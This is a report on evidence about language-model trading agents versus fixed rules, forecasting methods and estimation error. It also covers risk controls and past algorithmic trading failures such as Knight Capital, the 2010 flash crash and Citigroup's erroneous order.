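The trend rule, which buys and sells when moving averages of a stock's price cross, beat every agent in 2026 and 2020, but five of the six models did better than the rule in 2022. The comparison needs some caution because the rule was the best of five simple rules in the benchmark. The other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, less than four of the six models did. The stock list also helps any strategy that holds on to winners, because it contains companies that are large today. An investor who bought equal amounts of all 56 stocks at the start of 2020 would have made 40.1% that year.

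News added little to the agents' returns. The five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with favourable headlines, but when the researchers removed the headlines for two of the models, the average return changed by only 0.3 percentage points. Giving each stock another company's headlines lowered the average return by 2.2 points, which was well within the margin of error. By the time these agents could trade, other investors had already moved the price. An agent that reacts within minutes might do better, but a smaller test with minute-by-minute prices found no measurable profit from doing so.

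The models were better at following instructions about how much to invest. When the prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. Its largest drawdown shrank by 9 points, but its choice of stocks didn't improve. Other models may follow rules less well. *LiveMACE* (2026), a month-long paper-trading test, scored five of them on rule-following from 0 to 1. Their scores ranged from 0.61 for Qwen3-Max to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

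Most of the benchmark's models are small or mid-sized, and the three Claude models were run with only one seed per period. All six models used the same prompt and had no tools, long-term memory or data of their own. The stock list covers only very large companies, whose prices absorb news quickly. The benchmark therefore doesn't settle whether a stronger model, or one with better information, could find an edge. Memorized price history is less of a concern, because GPT-5.6 Luna could recall the 2022 price moves of many individual stocks, but real names did not improve its forecasts.

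### Results that favour the agents

The best result for an agent's stock picks comes from Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. Every trading night from April 2025, they asked a leading US model to search the web and score each of about 1,000 large US stocks from −5 to +5. They don't name the model, which they updated whenever a new version came out. A hypothetical portfolio bought the 20 highest-scoring stocks at the next morning's open, giving larger companies more weight, and replaced them a day later. By January 2026 it had gained about 50%, while an index of the same stocks gained 26%.

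The paper's text reports an alpha of 0.184% a day (t-statistic 2.46), which would add up to about 46% a year, and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. Its regression tables give higher figures, an alpha of 0.334% and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its text and tables may come from different versions of the data.

Look-ahead is the study's strong point, because the scores were on record before the market opened.

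Trading costs matter more than the paper suggests. Chen and Pu compare the alpha of 18.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with a typical spread of 1.6, but they don't deduct costs from the returns. On an average day, 57% of the portfolio's stocks were new. If each purchase and sale cost 5 basis points, the minimum charge in *Beta, Not Alpha*, this turnover would cost roughly 6 basis points a day. The alpha would still be positive, but its t-statistic would fall to about 1.7. With the larger alpha in the tables, the t-statistic would stay above 2.

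Chen and Pu's reported market beta of about 0.3 is also odd, because the model gave its highest average scores to Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft, which usually move at least as much as the market. A timing mismatch could explain this. The portfolio's returns are measured from one morning's open to the next, while the standard published factor returns are measured from close to close. If the regression used those factor returns, it would understate the portfolio's market exposure and count part of the market's rise as alpha. With a beta of 1, the alpha would be closer to 0.1% a day before costs.

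The main result covers only 158 trading days, in a strongly rising market. The alpha shrinks steadily as the portfolio grows from the top 10 stocks to the top 100, which is some evidence of a real signal, since this should happen if the stocks the model scores highest are its best picks. But the 20 lowest-scoring stocks did not do measurably worse than expected from their exposures, and across all 1,000 stocks the scores had almost no correlation with the next day's return.

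The model in this study only ranked stocks, while a fixed rule determined the position sizes and when to sell. The result is therefore evidence for using a model's forecasts inside a rules-based strategy. The study didn't test how the same model would perform if it also chose when to trade and how much to risk.

A team from Tsinghua University tested trading agents on Chinese stocks and found that most of what they earned came from market and style exposure, according to *Beta, Not Alpha*. The team hid the companies' identities and had several models trade from the start of 2024 to April 2026, according to *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026). Qwen 3.6 Plus had the highest return of these models, 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A Kimi model lost 24.2%.

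Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* cites another study, *Beyond Prompting*, which reports an annualised return of about 54%, and suggests that such results are probably too good to be true.

Some professional investors use language models to choose investments. Intelligent Alpha runs a fund that combines them with company filings, analysts' forecasts and transcripts of earnings calls. According to Awesome Capital, ChatGPT correctly predicted whether analysts would raise or lower their earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. Predicting these revisions is useful if share prices don't already reflect them, but the 68% figure doesn't measure trading returns.

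OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these contests, so an agent today may do better than the losses suggest. The most encouraging sign is that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made a profit in Gu and colleagues' simulated trades, but neither model took part in the live contests.

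## When fixed rules do better than forecasts, and when they do not

A simple trend rule made more money than every agent in two of the three periods covered by *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. A rule can do better even though it ignores useful information, because forecasts rely on estimates from past data, and errors in those estimates can lose more money than the extra information makes.

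### Why equal weighting is hard to beat

Equal weighting is about the simplest rule. An investor with 25 assets puts a twenty-fifth of the money into each and restores those proportions at regular intervals. This requires no estimates. The standard alternative is mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It aims for the best trade-off between expected return and volatility. For 25 assets, it requires 350 estimates, made up of 25 expected returns, 25 volatilities and 300 correlations. For 50 assets, it requires 1,325.

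DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weighting with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Many of the models corrected for estimation error. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal weighting in Sharpe ratio, turnover, or the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

In an earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example of how a small error grows. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimiser calculates its weight as:

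(9 − 0.99 × 8) / [(9 − 0.99 × 8) + (8 − 0.99 × 9)] = 1.08 / 0.17 = 6.35

A $10,000 account would therefore hold $63,500 of the first asset and a short position of $53,500 in the second. Its true expected return is still 8%, but its volatility is 26% instead of 20%. If next month's estimate is higher for the second asset by the same amount, the investor has to trade about $234,000 to reverse the positions. At 5 basis points, that costs $117, or more than 1% of the account.

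An error of one percentage point is ordinary. Even with ten years of data, the estimated difference between these two assets' returns has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The estimate of either asset's expected return alone has a standard error of 6.3 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take 400 years of data.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that, with US stock market data, an optimiser needs about 3,000 months of returns to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. In practice, investors use 60 or 120 months. A simplified calculation gives similar figures. If the volatilities and correlations are known and only the expected returns have to be estimated, the optimiser does better on average when:

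years of data > number of assets / (*S*² − *E*²)

If the best possible portfolio has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.52 and the equally weighted one has a ratio of 0.42, the optimiser needs about 266 years (3,200 months) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and twice as long with 50. If the best possible portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1, the optimiser would need 30 years with 25 assets and only six with five. Optimising can therefore be worthwhile when there are few assets and the best possible portfolio is much better than the equally weighted one.

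The model with the highest Sharpe ratios in the 2006 draft did not use expected returns. It minimised volatility and did not allow short positions, but it was never significantly better than equal weighting. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison and found that equal weighting was still hard to beat.

The original tests used industry sectors, country indexes and other broad portfolios, so the collapse of one company hardly mattered. An owner who splits an account equally among five stocks takes more risk than these tests covered. DeMiguel and colleagues propose equal weighting as a benchmark and don't recommend it as a strategy.

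### What a fixed rule misses

Even equal weighting relies on a crude forecast that every asset is equally attractive, and the forecast behind a more specific rule can easily be wrong. Li, Kim and colleagues retested FinMem and FinAgent over six months from October 2022 and compared them with several fixed rules. A rule based on Bollinger bands, which mark prices unusually far from their recent average, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.1 on Microsoft but lost money on Tesla, Netflix and Amazon. FinAgent outperformed all the fixed rules on Tesla.

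Fixed rules also become less profitable over time. Researchers have published hundreds of rules, called anomalies, for picking stocks by characteristics such as company size or recent returns. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) cites Chen and Velikov's estimates that, across 204 anomalies, the average one has lost about 0.01% a month after trading costs since 2005, and has earned only 0.04% a month with the cheapest execution. Part of the original profit was probably luck, and other investors may have removed some of the rest by trading on the same rules.

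Conditions can also change suddenly. According to Preqin's *Discretionary CTAs are outperforming their systematic counterparts*, computer-driven futures funds struggled in the volatile markets of the COVID-19 pandemic, while funds run by human judgement did better. This is only one episode, and computer-driven funds may do better in the next crisis.

A rule can react only to the kinds of news its author thought of, but a language model can also interpret new kinds. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026. It describes a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT's reading of headlines published after its training cutoff helped predict later price moves, especially for smaller companies and after bad news. The effect weakened as more people used such models, so forecasting methods can also become less effective over time.

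### Machine-learned forecasts

Stronger evidence for forecasting comes from models trained directly on market data. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) compared several methods on nearly 30,000 stocks from 1957 to 2016, using more than 900 predictors built from 94 company characteristics, eight economic series and 74 industry labels. The table shows the share of the variation in individual stocks' monthly returns that each method predicted on data it had not been trained on. A negative share means the forecasts did worse than always predicting zero.

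| Method | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Regression on three well-known predictors | 0.16% |
| Plain regression on all 900+ predictors | Far below zero |
| Regression that shrinks or drops weak predictors | 0.11% |
| Regression on a few combinations of the predictors | 0.26% to 0.27% |
| Decision trees and neural networks | 0.33% to 0.40% |

Plain regression failed because, like the portfolio optimiser, it had too much to estimate. The trees and neural networks did better because they could pick up interactions between predictors. Even among these models, simpler versions worked best. The neural networks performed best with three hidden layers, and Gu, Kelly and Xiu attribute this limit to the small amount of data and the weak signal.

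The best methods explained less than 1% of the variation, but a small forecasting advantage can add up over thousands of stocks. A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest neural network forecasts and sold short the lowest tenth had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, against 0.61 for one that used the three-predictor regression. Using the forecasts to time the S&P 500 gave a ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for buying and holding.

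Trading costs would reduce these gains. The long-short portfolio's Sharpe ratio rose to 2.45 when it weighted stocks equally instead of by company size. This suggests the forecasts worked best on small stocks, which are usually expensive to trade. Zhu and Cai cite work by Jensen and colleagues showing that models trained only to predict returns tend to select short-lived opportunities that earn little after costs. Including costs in the training leads to different trades.

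The same caution applies to newer models pretrained on many kinds of numerical data. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) reports Sharpe ratios before costs and warns that costs could take much of the gain from trading every day.

### The dispute over very large models

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models greatly understate how predictable the stock market is, and they favour models with more parameters than observations. In one example, they turned 15 predictors into 12,000 features and fitted them to only 12 months of returns. A model this large can match its training data exactly, which normally leads to poor forecasts, but researchers in other fields have found that very large models can still predict well.

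Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that this model's forecast is just a weighted average of the 12 past returns:

forecast = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*r*₁₂

The model weights each past month by how closely its predictors resemble today's. Most predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, change slowly, so recent months are most similar and get the most weight. The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen, which is a momentum strategy. It also takes smaller positions when the predictors have been volatile.

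To find out whether the model had learned this strategy from the data, Nagel altered the past returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The model's trades still followed momentum, and they lost money. Nagel also scrambled the predictors to remove most of their useful information, and the strategy did almost as well as before.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, find that the very large models do not beat the historical average return as a forecast. They trace the models' apparent success to predictors that had not been centred on zero, which let the models copy the historical average. Once they centred the predictors, the models' forecasting ability disappeared.

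Kelly, who also works for the investment firm AQR, and Malamud reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that these and similar challenges have little bearing on their theory or results. They distinguish the number of features from a model's effective complexity, a distinction Guo and colleagues also use. A model with 1,000 features and a very heavy penalty on large coefficients behaves as if it had one parameter, the average return, while an unpenalised regression on 15 predictors has 16 parameters.

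According to the theory in *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026), the large models can beat a forecast of zero if the predictors contain the right kind of signal and the penalty is strong enough. A weaker signal requires a stronger penalty. If the link between predictors and returns drifts over time, the model needs a stronger signal to start with, and if the signal fades after training, extra features make the damage worse. Laguerre used the theory to set a minimum penalty, and the resulting portfolios did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy, which bets that recent moves will reverse.

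Nagel's test with altered returns is the most persuasive evidence in this dispute, because a model that had learned from its data would have changed its bets when the returns changed. But it is evidence only against learning from 12 months of one market's returns. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had decades of data on thousands of stocks, so their results don't depend on the outcome of his test.

### Systematic and discretionary funds

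Hedge funds offer a longer comparison with real money. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, divided more than 9,000 funds into systematic ones, where computers trade by rules, and discretionary ones, where people make the daily decisions. Macro funds bet on broad markets such as currencies and bonds, while equity funds trade stocks. These are average yearly results from June 1996 to December 2014, after fees:

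| | Return above cash | Alpha | Alpha divided by its volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds had a much higher alpha than discretionary ones, but they also took more than twice as much risk. The difference in alpha had a t-statistic of 1.66, below the usual threshold of 2. The difference also depends on the risk adjustment, which adds about 3.2 percentage points to the systematic macro funds' alpha because they held positions that pay off when markets become volatile. For equity funds, the difference in alpha was close to zero.

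The choice of fund mattered more than the choice of style. Within each style, a fund at the 75th percentile had an annual alpha 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points higher than one at the 25th.

The researchers sorted the funds by searching their descriptions for terms such as "algorithm", "model" and "system", which must have put some in the wrong group. Several of the researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds. The larger problem is that a systematic fund can trade on a computer's forecasts, so the study compares computers with people rather than rules with forecasts. It therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether an agent should follow a rule.

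A newer study by Chen, Sialm and Xu, which Zhu and Cai describe, compares hedge funds that use AI with those that don't. The AI funds did better at first, but their lead later shrank, even among the earliest adopters. If competition caused the decline, an agent's good record from two years ago may be weak evidence that it still has an edge.

### Five tests for acting on a forecast

An owner should let an agent trade on its own forecasts only after it has beaten the simple rule it would replace. Five tests help the owner decide whether the agent is ready.

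- **An edge after costs.** The agent has made money beyond its market exposure, on forecasts it recorded before the outcomes were known.
- **Fast and plentiful feedback.** The number of independent trades needed to reach a t-statistic of 2 is roughly (2 × volatility per trade / average edge)². If trades earn 0.3% on average with a volatility of 6%, that is 1,600 trades. An agent that makes 100 a week gets there in four months, while one that makes one a month needs 133 years.
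- **Small and reversible losses.** The owner can afford a long run of wrong forecasts, and can close any position before it does serious damage.
- **Conditions like those tested.** In the long backtest by Li, Kim and colleagues, the language-model agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. A test in a rising market alone would have missed the more dangerous fault.
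- **A market deep enough for the trade.** By the square-root approximation, an order moves the price by about daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume). A $10,000 order moves a stock with 4% volatility and $1 million of daily trading by about 0.4%. For a stock with 2% volatility and $1 billion of daily trading, the figure is less than 0.01%.

Smaller positions can often fix a problem with losses or market depth, but they can't give an agent an edge. An agent that gets too little feedback to show that it has one should follow a fixed rule.

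### A pension, earnings news and leveraged crypto

| Test | Rebalancing a pension | Trading on earnings news | Leveraged crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge after costs | Not shown | Not shown for large stocks | Not shown |
| Feedback | A few decisions a year | Thousands of announcements a year | Fast |
| Losses | Can reduce retirement income | Small if each trade is small | Can take the whole stake quickly |
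| Conditions | Vary over decades | Repeat each quarter, but competitors adapt | Change quickly |
| Depth | Good for broad funds | Poor for the smallest companies | Good for the largest coins, poor for many others |

Suppose a $200,000 pension holds 60% in a stock fund and 40% in bonds, and the rule is to rebalance when the stock share leaves the range from 55% to 65%. If stocks rise 25% and bonds don't move, the stock share reaches 65.2%, and the agent sells $12,000 of stocks to get back to 60%. An agent that expects the rise to continue might delay the sale, but it would make so few of these decisions that the owner might retire before finding out whether its forecasts helped. The 60% target also mostly reflects how much risk the owner wants to take, which a market forecast doesn't change. The agent can carry out the rule, but it should not act on its own forecast here.

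Earnings news is the most promising of the three cases because 500 companies make 2,000 quarterly announcements a year and each trade can be small, but a profitable edge is hard to find. *Beta, Not Alpha* tested a rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and sold it short after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when look-ahead let it trade on news before publication, but it lost 0.067% per trade with the correct times.

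An agent may assess an announcement better than this rule does. Zhu and Cai report a study by Koijen and Levy in which AI agents explained nearly 20% of the variation in returns around earnings announcements, compared with about 8% for a standard benchmark. But part of the price move happens before anyone can trade on it. The evidence is better for smaller companies, though their shares cost more to trade. An owner could reasonably test such an agent with simulated trades, and then with small sums if it shows a profit after costs.

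**Leveraged crypto.** Suppose an agent puts up $2,000 to buy $20,000 of Bitcoin perpetual contracts. These contracts have no expiry date, and traders on one side regularly pay funding to those on the other to keep the price close to Bitcoin's. If buyers pay 0.01% of their position every eight hours, the agent pays $6 a day, or 9% of its $2,000 over 30 days.

With tenfold leverage, a fall of about 10% wipes out the stake, and the exchange will usually close the position somewhat earlier. If Bitcoin's daily volatility is 3% and its price has no tendency to rise or fall, the chance of a 10% fall within 30 days is roughly one half. The agent could correctly forecast that Bitcoin will be higher in a month and still lose its whole stake before then. It would need to forecast the path of the price as well as the final price. Most of the models in the first Alpha Arena round lost money on leveraged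 contracts like these. An owner can test an agent's crypto forecasts with a small unleveraged position.

### Combining a rule with a forecast

An owner can also make the rule the default and let the agent depart from it within a fixed range. In the pension, the owner might set the stock share at 60% and let the agent choose anything from 57% to 63%. If the agent chooses 63% and stocks fall 40% while bonds don't move, the account loses $2,400 (1.2% of its value) more than it would have under the rule. An agent free to put everything into stocks could lose an extra $32,000 in the same fall.

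The range should be a hard limit, and each departure from the rule should expire, for example after a month, so that an old forecast doesn't become permanent. The owner can also measure the agent's contribution by subtracting what the rule alone would have earned, which removes most of the market's movement. That contribution will be small even when the agent is right. If stocks beat bonds by 10 percentage points, the extra 3% in stocks adds $600, which may not cover the cost of running the agent.

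A blend gives the agent more influence as its record improves. If the errors of the rule and the agent are unrelated and neither is biased, the best weight for the agent's forecast is:

agent's weight = *R*² / (*R*² + *A*²)

*R* is the typical size of the rule's errors, and *A* is the typical size of the agent's. If the rule is typically wrong by 2 points and the agent by 4, the agent's forecast gets a weight of 20%. When the rule implies a return of 6% and the agent forecasts 16%, the blended forecast is 8%. Like the shrinkage factor for position sizes, this weight takes a lot of data to estimate. One of the 14 models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested blended equal weighting with the minimum-volatility portfolio, and it did not consistently beat equal weighting either.

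Splitting the money between a fixed rule and the agent avoids the need to estimate how much weight the agent's forecasts deserve. Suppose an owner gives $9,000 to the rule and $1,000 to the agent, allows no leverage or short positions, and never moves money between the two. If the rule gains 5% and the agent gains 20%, the agent's share of the total grows from 10% to 11.3%. If the agent instead loses half its money while the rule breaks even, its share falls to 5.3%. The agent can never lose more than the $1,000 it started with. Its share responds slowly to results, which is an advantage when a few good months may be luck.

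The agent's share can also start at zero. Zhu and Cai recommend first testing the agent on past data, then recording its decisions without trading, then placing paper orders, and only then using a small amount of real money. Each substantially updated version should start a new record, because the old record describes a different agent.

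## What failed in past algorithmic trading incidents

Good forecasts and sensible position sizes don't protect an owner if the orders that reach the market are wrong. Regulators have examined several of the largest failures of computer trading in detail. Most of these cases predate agents built on language models, but the software involved performed many of the same steps.

| Incident | What failed | Loss | Missing control |
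|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Position sizes, when many funds held the same stocks | 5% to 30% in reported cases | Lower leverage |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | An order with no price limit | US shares briefly fell by nearly 1,000 Dow points | A minimum price |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | The software that sent orders | Over $460 million | A check on orders leaving the firm |
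| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Forecasts of house prices | $304 million write-down in one quarter | A cap on unsold houses |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Order entry, and warnings the trader could dismiss | $48 million | A hard limit on the whole order |
| Two Sigma, 2021–2023 | Control over changes to models | $165 million, repaid to clients | Approval of each change |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | The agent's record of its own holdings | Disputed | A balance check and a cap on transfers |

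### House prices that Zillow could not predict

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses, made minor repairs and resold them. Zillow based its offers on its own predictions of what each house would sell for some months later. In November 2021 it announced it would close the business. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Its management said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than it had anticipated.

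A company can overpay like this even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose it bids its model's estimates for houses worth $400,000, and half the estimates are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. Owners who know what their houses are worth turn down the offers of $380,000 and accept the offers of $420,000, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. This is another form of the winner's curse. The effect is weaker in practice, because some owners don't know what their house is worth and others will accept a low price for a quick sale.

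Houses also take time to resell, so a company may buy many of them before resales show that its forecasts were too high. It then can't sell thousands of houses quickly. A cap on unsold houses, raised only as resales confirmed the forecasts, would have limited the loss even if the forecasts were no better.

### Many funds in the same trades

In August 2007, many funds lost money because their models had chosen similar positions. The funds were market-neutral, meaning they held equal amounts long and short so that gains and losses from a move in the whole market would roughly cancel out. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% in the first part of that month. The worst losses began on 7 and 8 August, when the main share indexes showed no unusual movement.

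Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, betting that the gap will close:

weight of a stock = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of stocks

In 2006 the daily returns of this strategy had a standard deviation of 0.52%. On Tuesday 7 August 2007 it lost 1.16%, followed by 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 5.92%, and its loss for the whole week was only 0.43%.

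They think the most likely explanation is that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to sell a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. As it sold its long positions and bought back its short ones, it moved prices against every fund with the same holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, in some cases because of stop-loss rules, which moved prices further. A stop-loss that protects one account can add to the losses when many accounts use it at once.

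How much a fund lost depended on its leverage and on when it sold. A fund running the simulated strategy with four times the leverage would have lost 27.4% of its capital by Thursday evening. If it had kept all its positions, Friday's rebound would have reduced the loss to 3.7%. If it had sold half of them on Thursday evening, it would have ended the week down 15.6%. But on Thursday it would not have known that prices were about to rebound, and its lenders might not have let it wait.

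Khandani and Lo suggest that falling profits had led funds to use more leverage. Before costs, their simulated strategy earned an average of 0.44% a day in 2000 but only 0.13% in 2007. To earn as much as before, a fund would have needed about 3.4 times the leverage, which would also have multiplied its losses in a bad week.

This account of August 2007 relies on indirect evidence. In a follow-up paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back starting on 8 August, so each sale moved prices more. They had written in the first paper that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but in the second they doubted that even the funds involved had understood the wider picture.

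The funds could not easily have measured how many others held the same positions, but they could have used less leverage, which would have reduced their losses whatever the cause.

### An order with no price limit

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points within minutes. It soon recovered much of the loss and closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded that one large sale had set off the crash.

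The seller used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts their value at about $4.1 billion and reports that the seller apparently wanted to protect shares it already owned. A hedge like this reduces the seller's risk and does not require a forecast that the market will fall.

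The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 40,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 3,600 in the next. This works reasonably well when high volume means many buyers. But volume also rises when fast traders buy contracts and immediately sell them to each other. If this doubled volume to 80,000, the algorithm would sell 7,200, even though no new buyers had arrived.

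CNNMoney (2010) reports that high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales, and that the algorithm sold faster as volume rose. At a 9% share of trading volume, the algorithm could finish only after the market had traded more than 800,000 contracts. It completed the order in about 20 minutes.

A minimum price would have stopped the algorithm from selling into the worst of the fall, but it would also have left the seller's shares partly unprotected. A fixed limit on contracts sold per minute would have kept the algorithm from selling ever faster as trading volume rose.

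Other traders may have contributed to the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged the trader Navinder Sarao with placing large orders without intending to trade, and said the orders had added to the downward pressure on the day of the crash.

### Software that kept sending orders

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error back nine years.

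Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that halted it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch for a different purpose. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch still turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the shares Knight had already traded.

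In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with unintended long positions of $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million getting out of them. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
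- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a repair they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which turned on Power Peg there as well.

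Most of Knight's error checks ran before orders reached the router, but the fault was in the router itself. A final check comparing outgoing shares with the shares customers had ordered, or an automatic stop linked to the firm's total position, would have caught the error almost at once. Knight also had no clear instructions about when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule, one of the rules that require brokers to check orders.

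A trading agent could make a similar mistake if it bought 40 shares of ROAR for $2,000, didn't receive the confirmation, and tried again every minute. With $10,000 in cash and no borrowing, it would run out of money after five purchases, but with leverage it could keep buying for longer.

### Warnings that the trader could dismiss

Citigroup had many more checks in place when one of its London traders entered an order incorrectly on 2 May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

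The trader then checked a field that normally showed the value of the order, calculated by multiplying the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down and the price had defaulted to −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and these cancelled 58 of the 349 stock orders. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once with one click. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but it needed the missing data too, so its message said only that the basket's value could not be found. The trader dismissed the soft blocks and then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed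 a remaining total of about $196 billion.

| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading system | $189 billion |
| Still available to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trading system was set to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07, eleven minutes after sending the order, and cancelled the order at 9:10, but Citigroup lost $48 million.

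The people responsible for monitoring orders were not the first to spot the error. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it passed on none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, that desk called other traders and read the newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

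A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm never extended it to London. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

After the incident, Citigroup added a limit of $4 billion per basket in London. An order 60 times larger than the trader intended would total $3.5 billion, still under that limit. Citigroup also reduced the limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and added another based on the stock's usual daily trading volume.

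The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's other main financial regulator, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following a trade through all of them. Following a trade through could have revealed the gaps between the systems' controls. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

An owner who approves an agent's orders on a phone is in much the same position as this trader. After approving 200 sensible orders, the owner may well approve the next one without reading it, and the price on the approval screen may come from the same faulty feed that misled the agent.

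### Models that changed without permission

Two Sigma, a hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion, uses computer models to forecast how securities will perform. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, a Two Sigma employee, secretly altered at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told Two Sigma that the models produced original forecasts, but according to the SEC, his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

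Copied forecasts can cause losses even if the originals are good. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of ten models, each with a weight of 10%. If one forecast is secretly a copy of another, the copied forecast has a total weight of 20%, and its errors cost twice as much. The firm may also mistake the two models' agreement for extra evidence. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma bought and sold securities in different amounts and concentrations than it had intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million.

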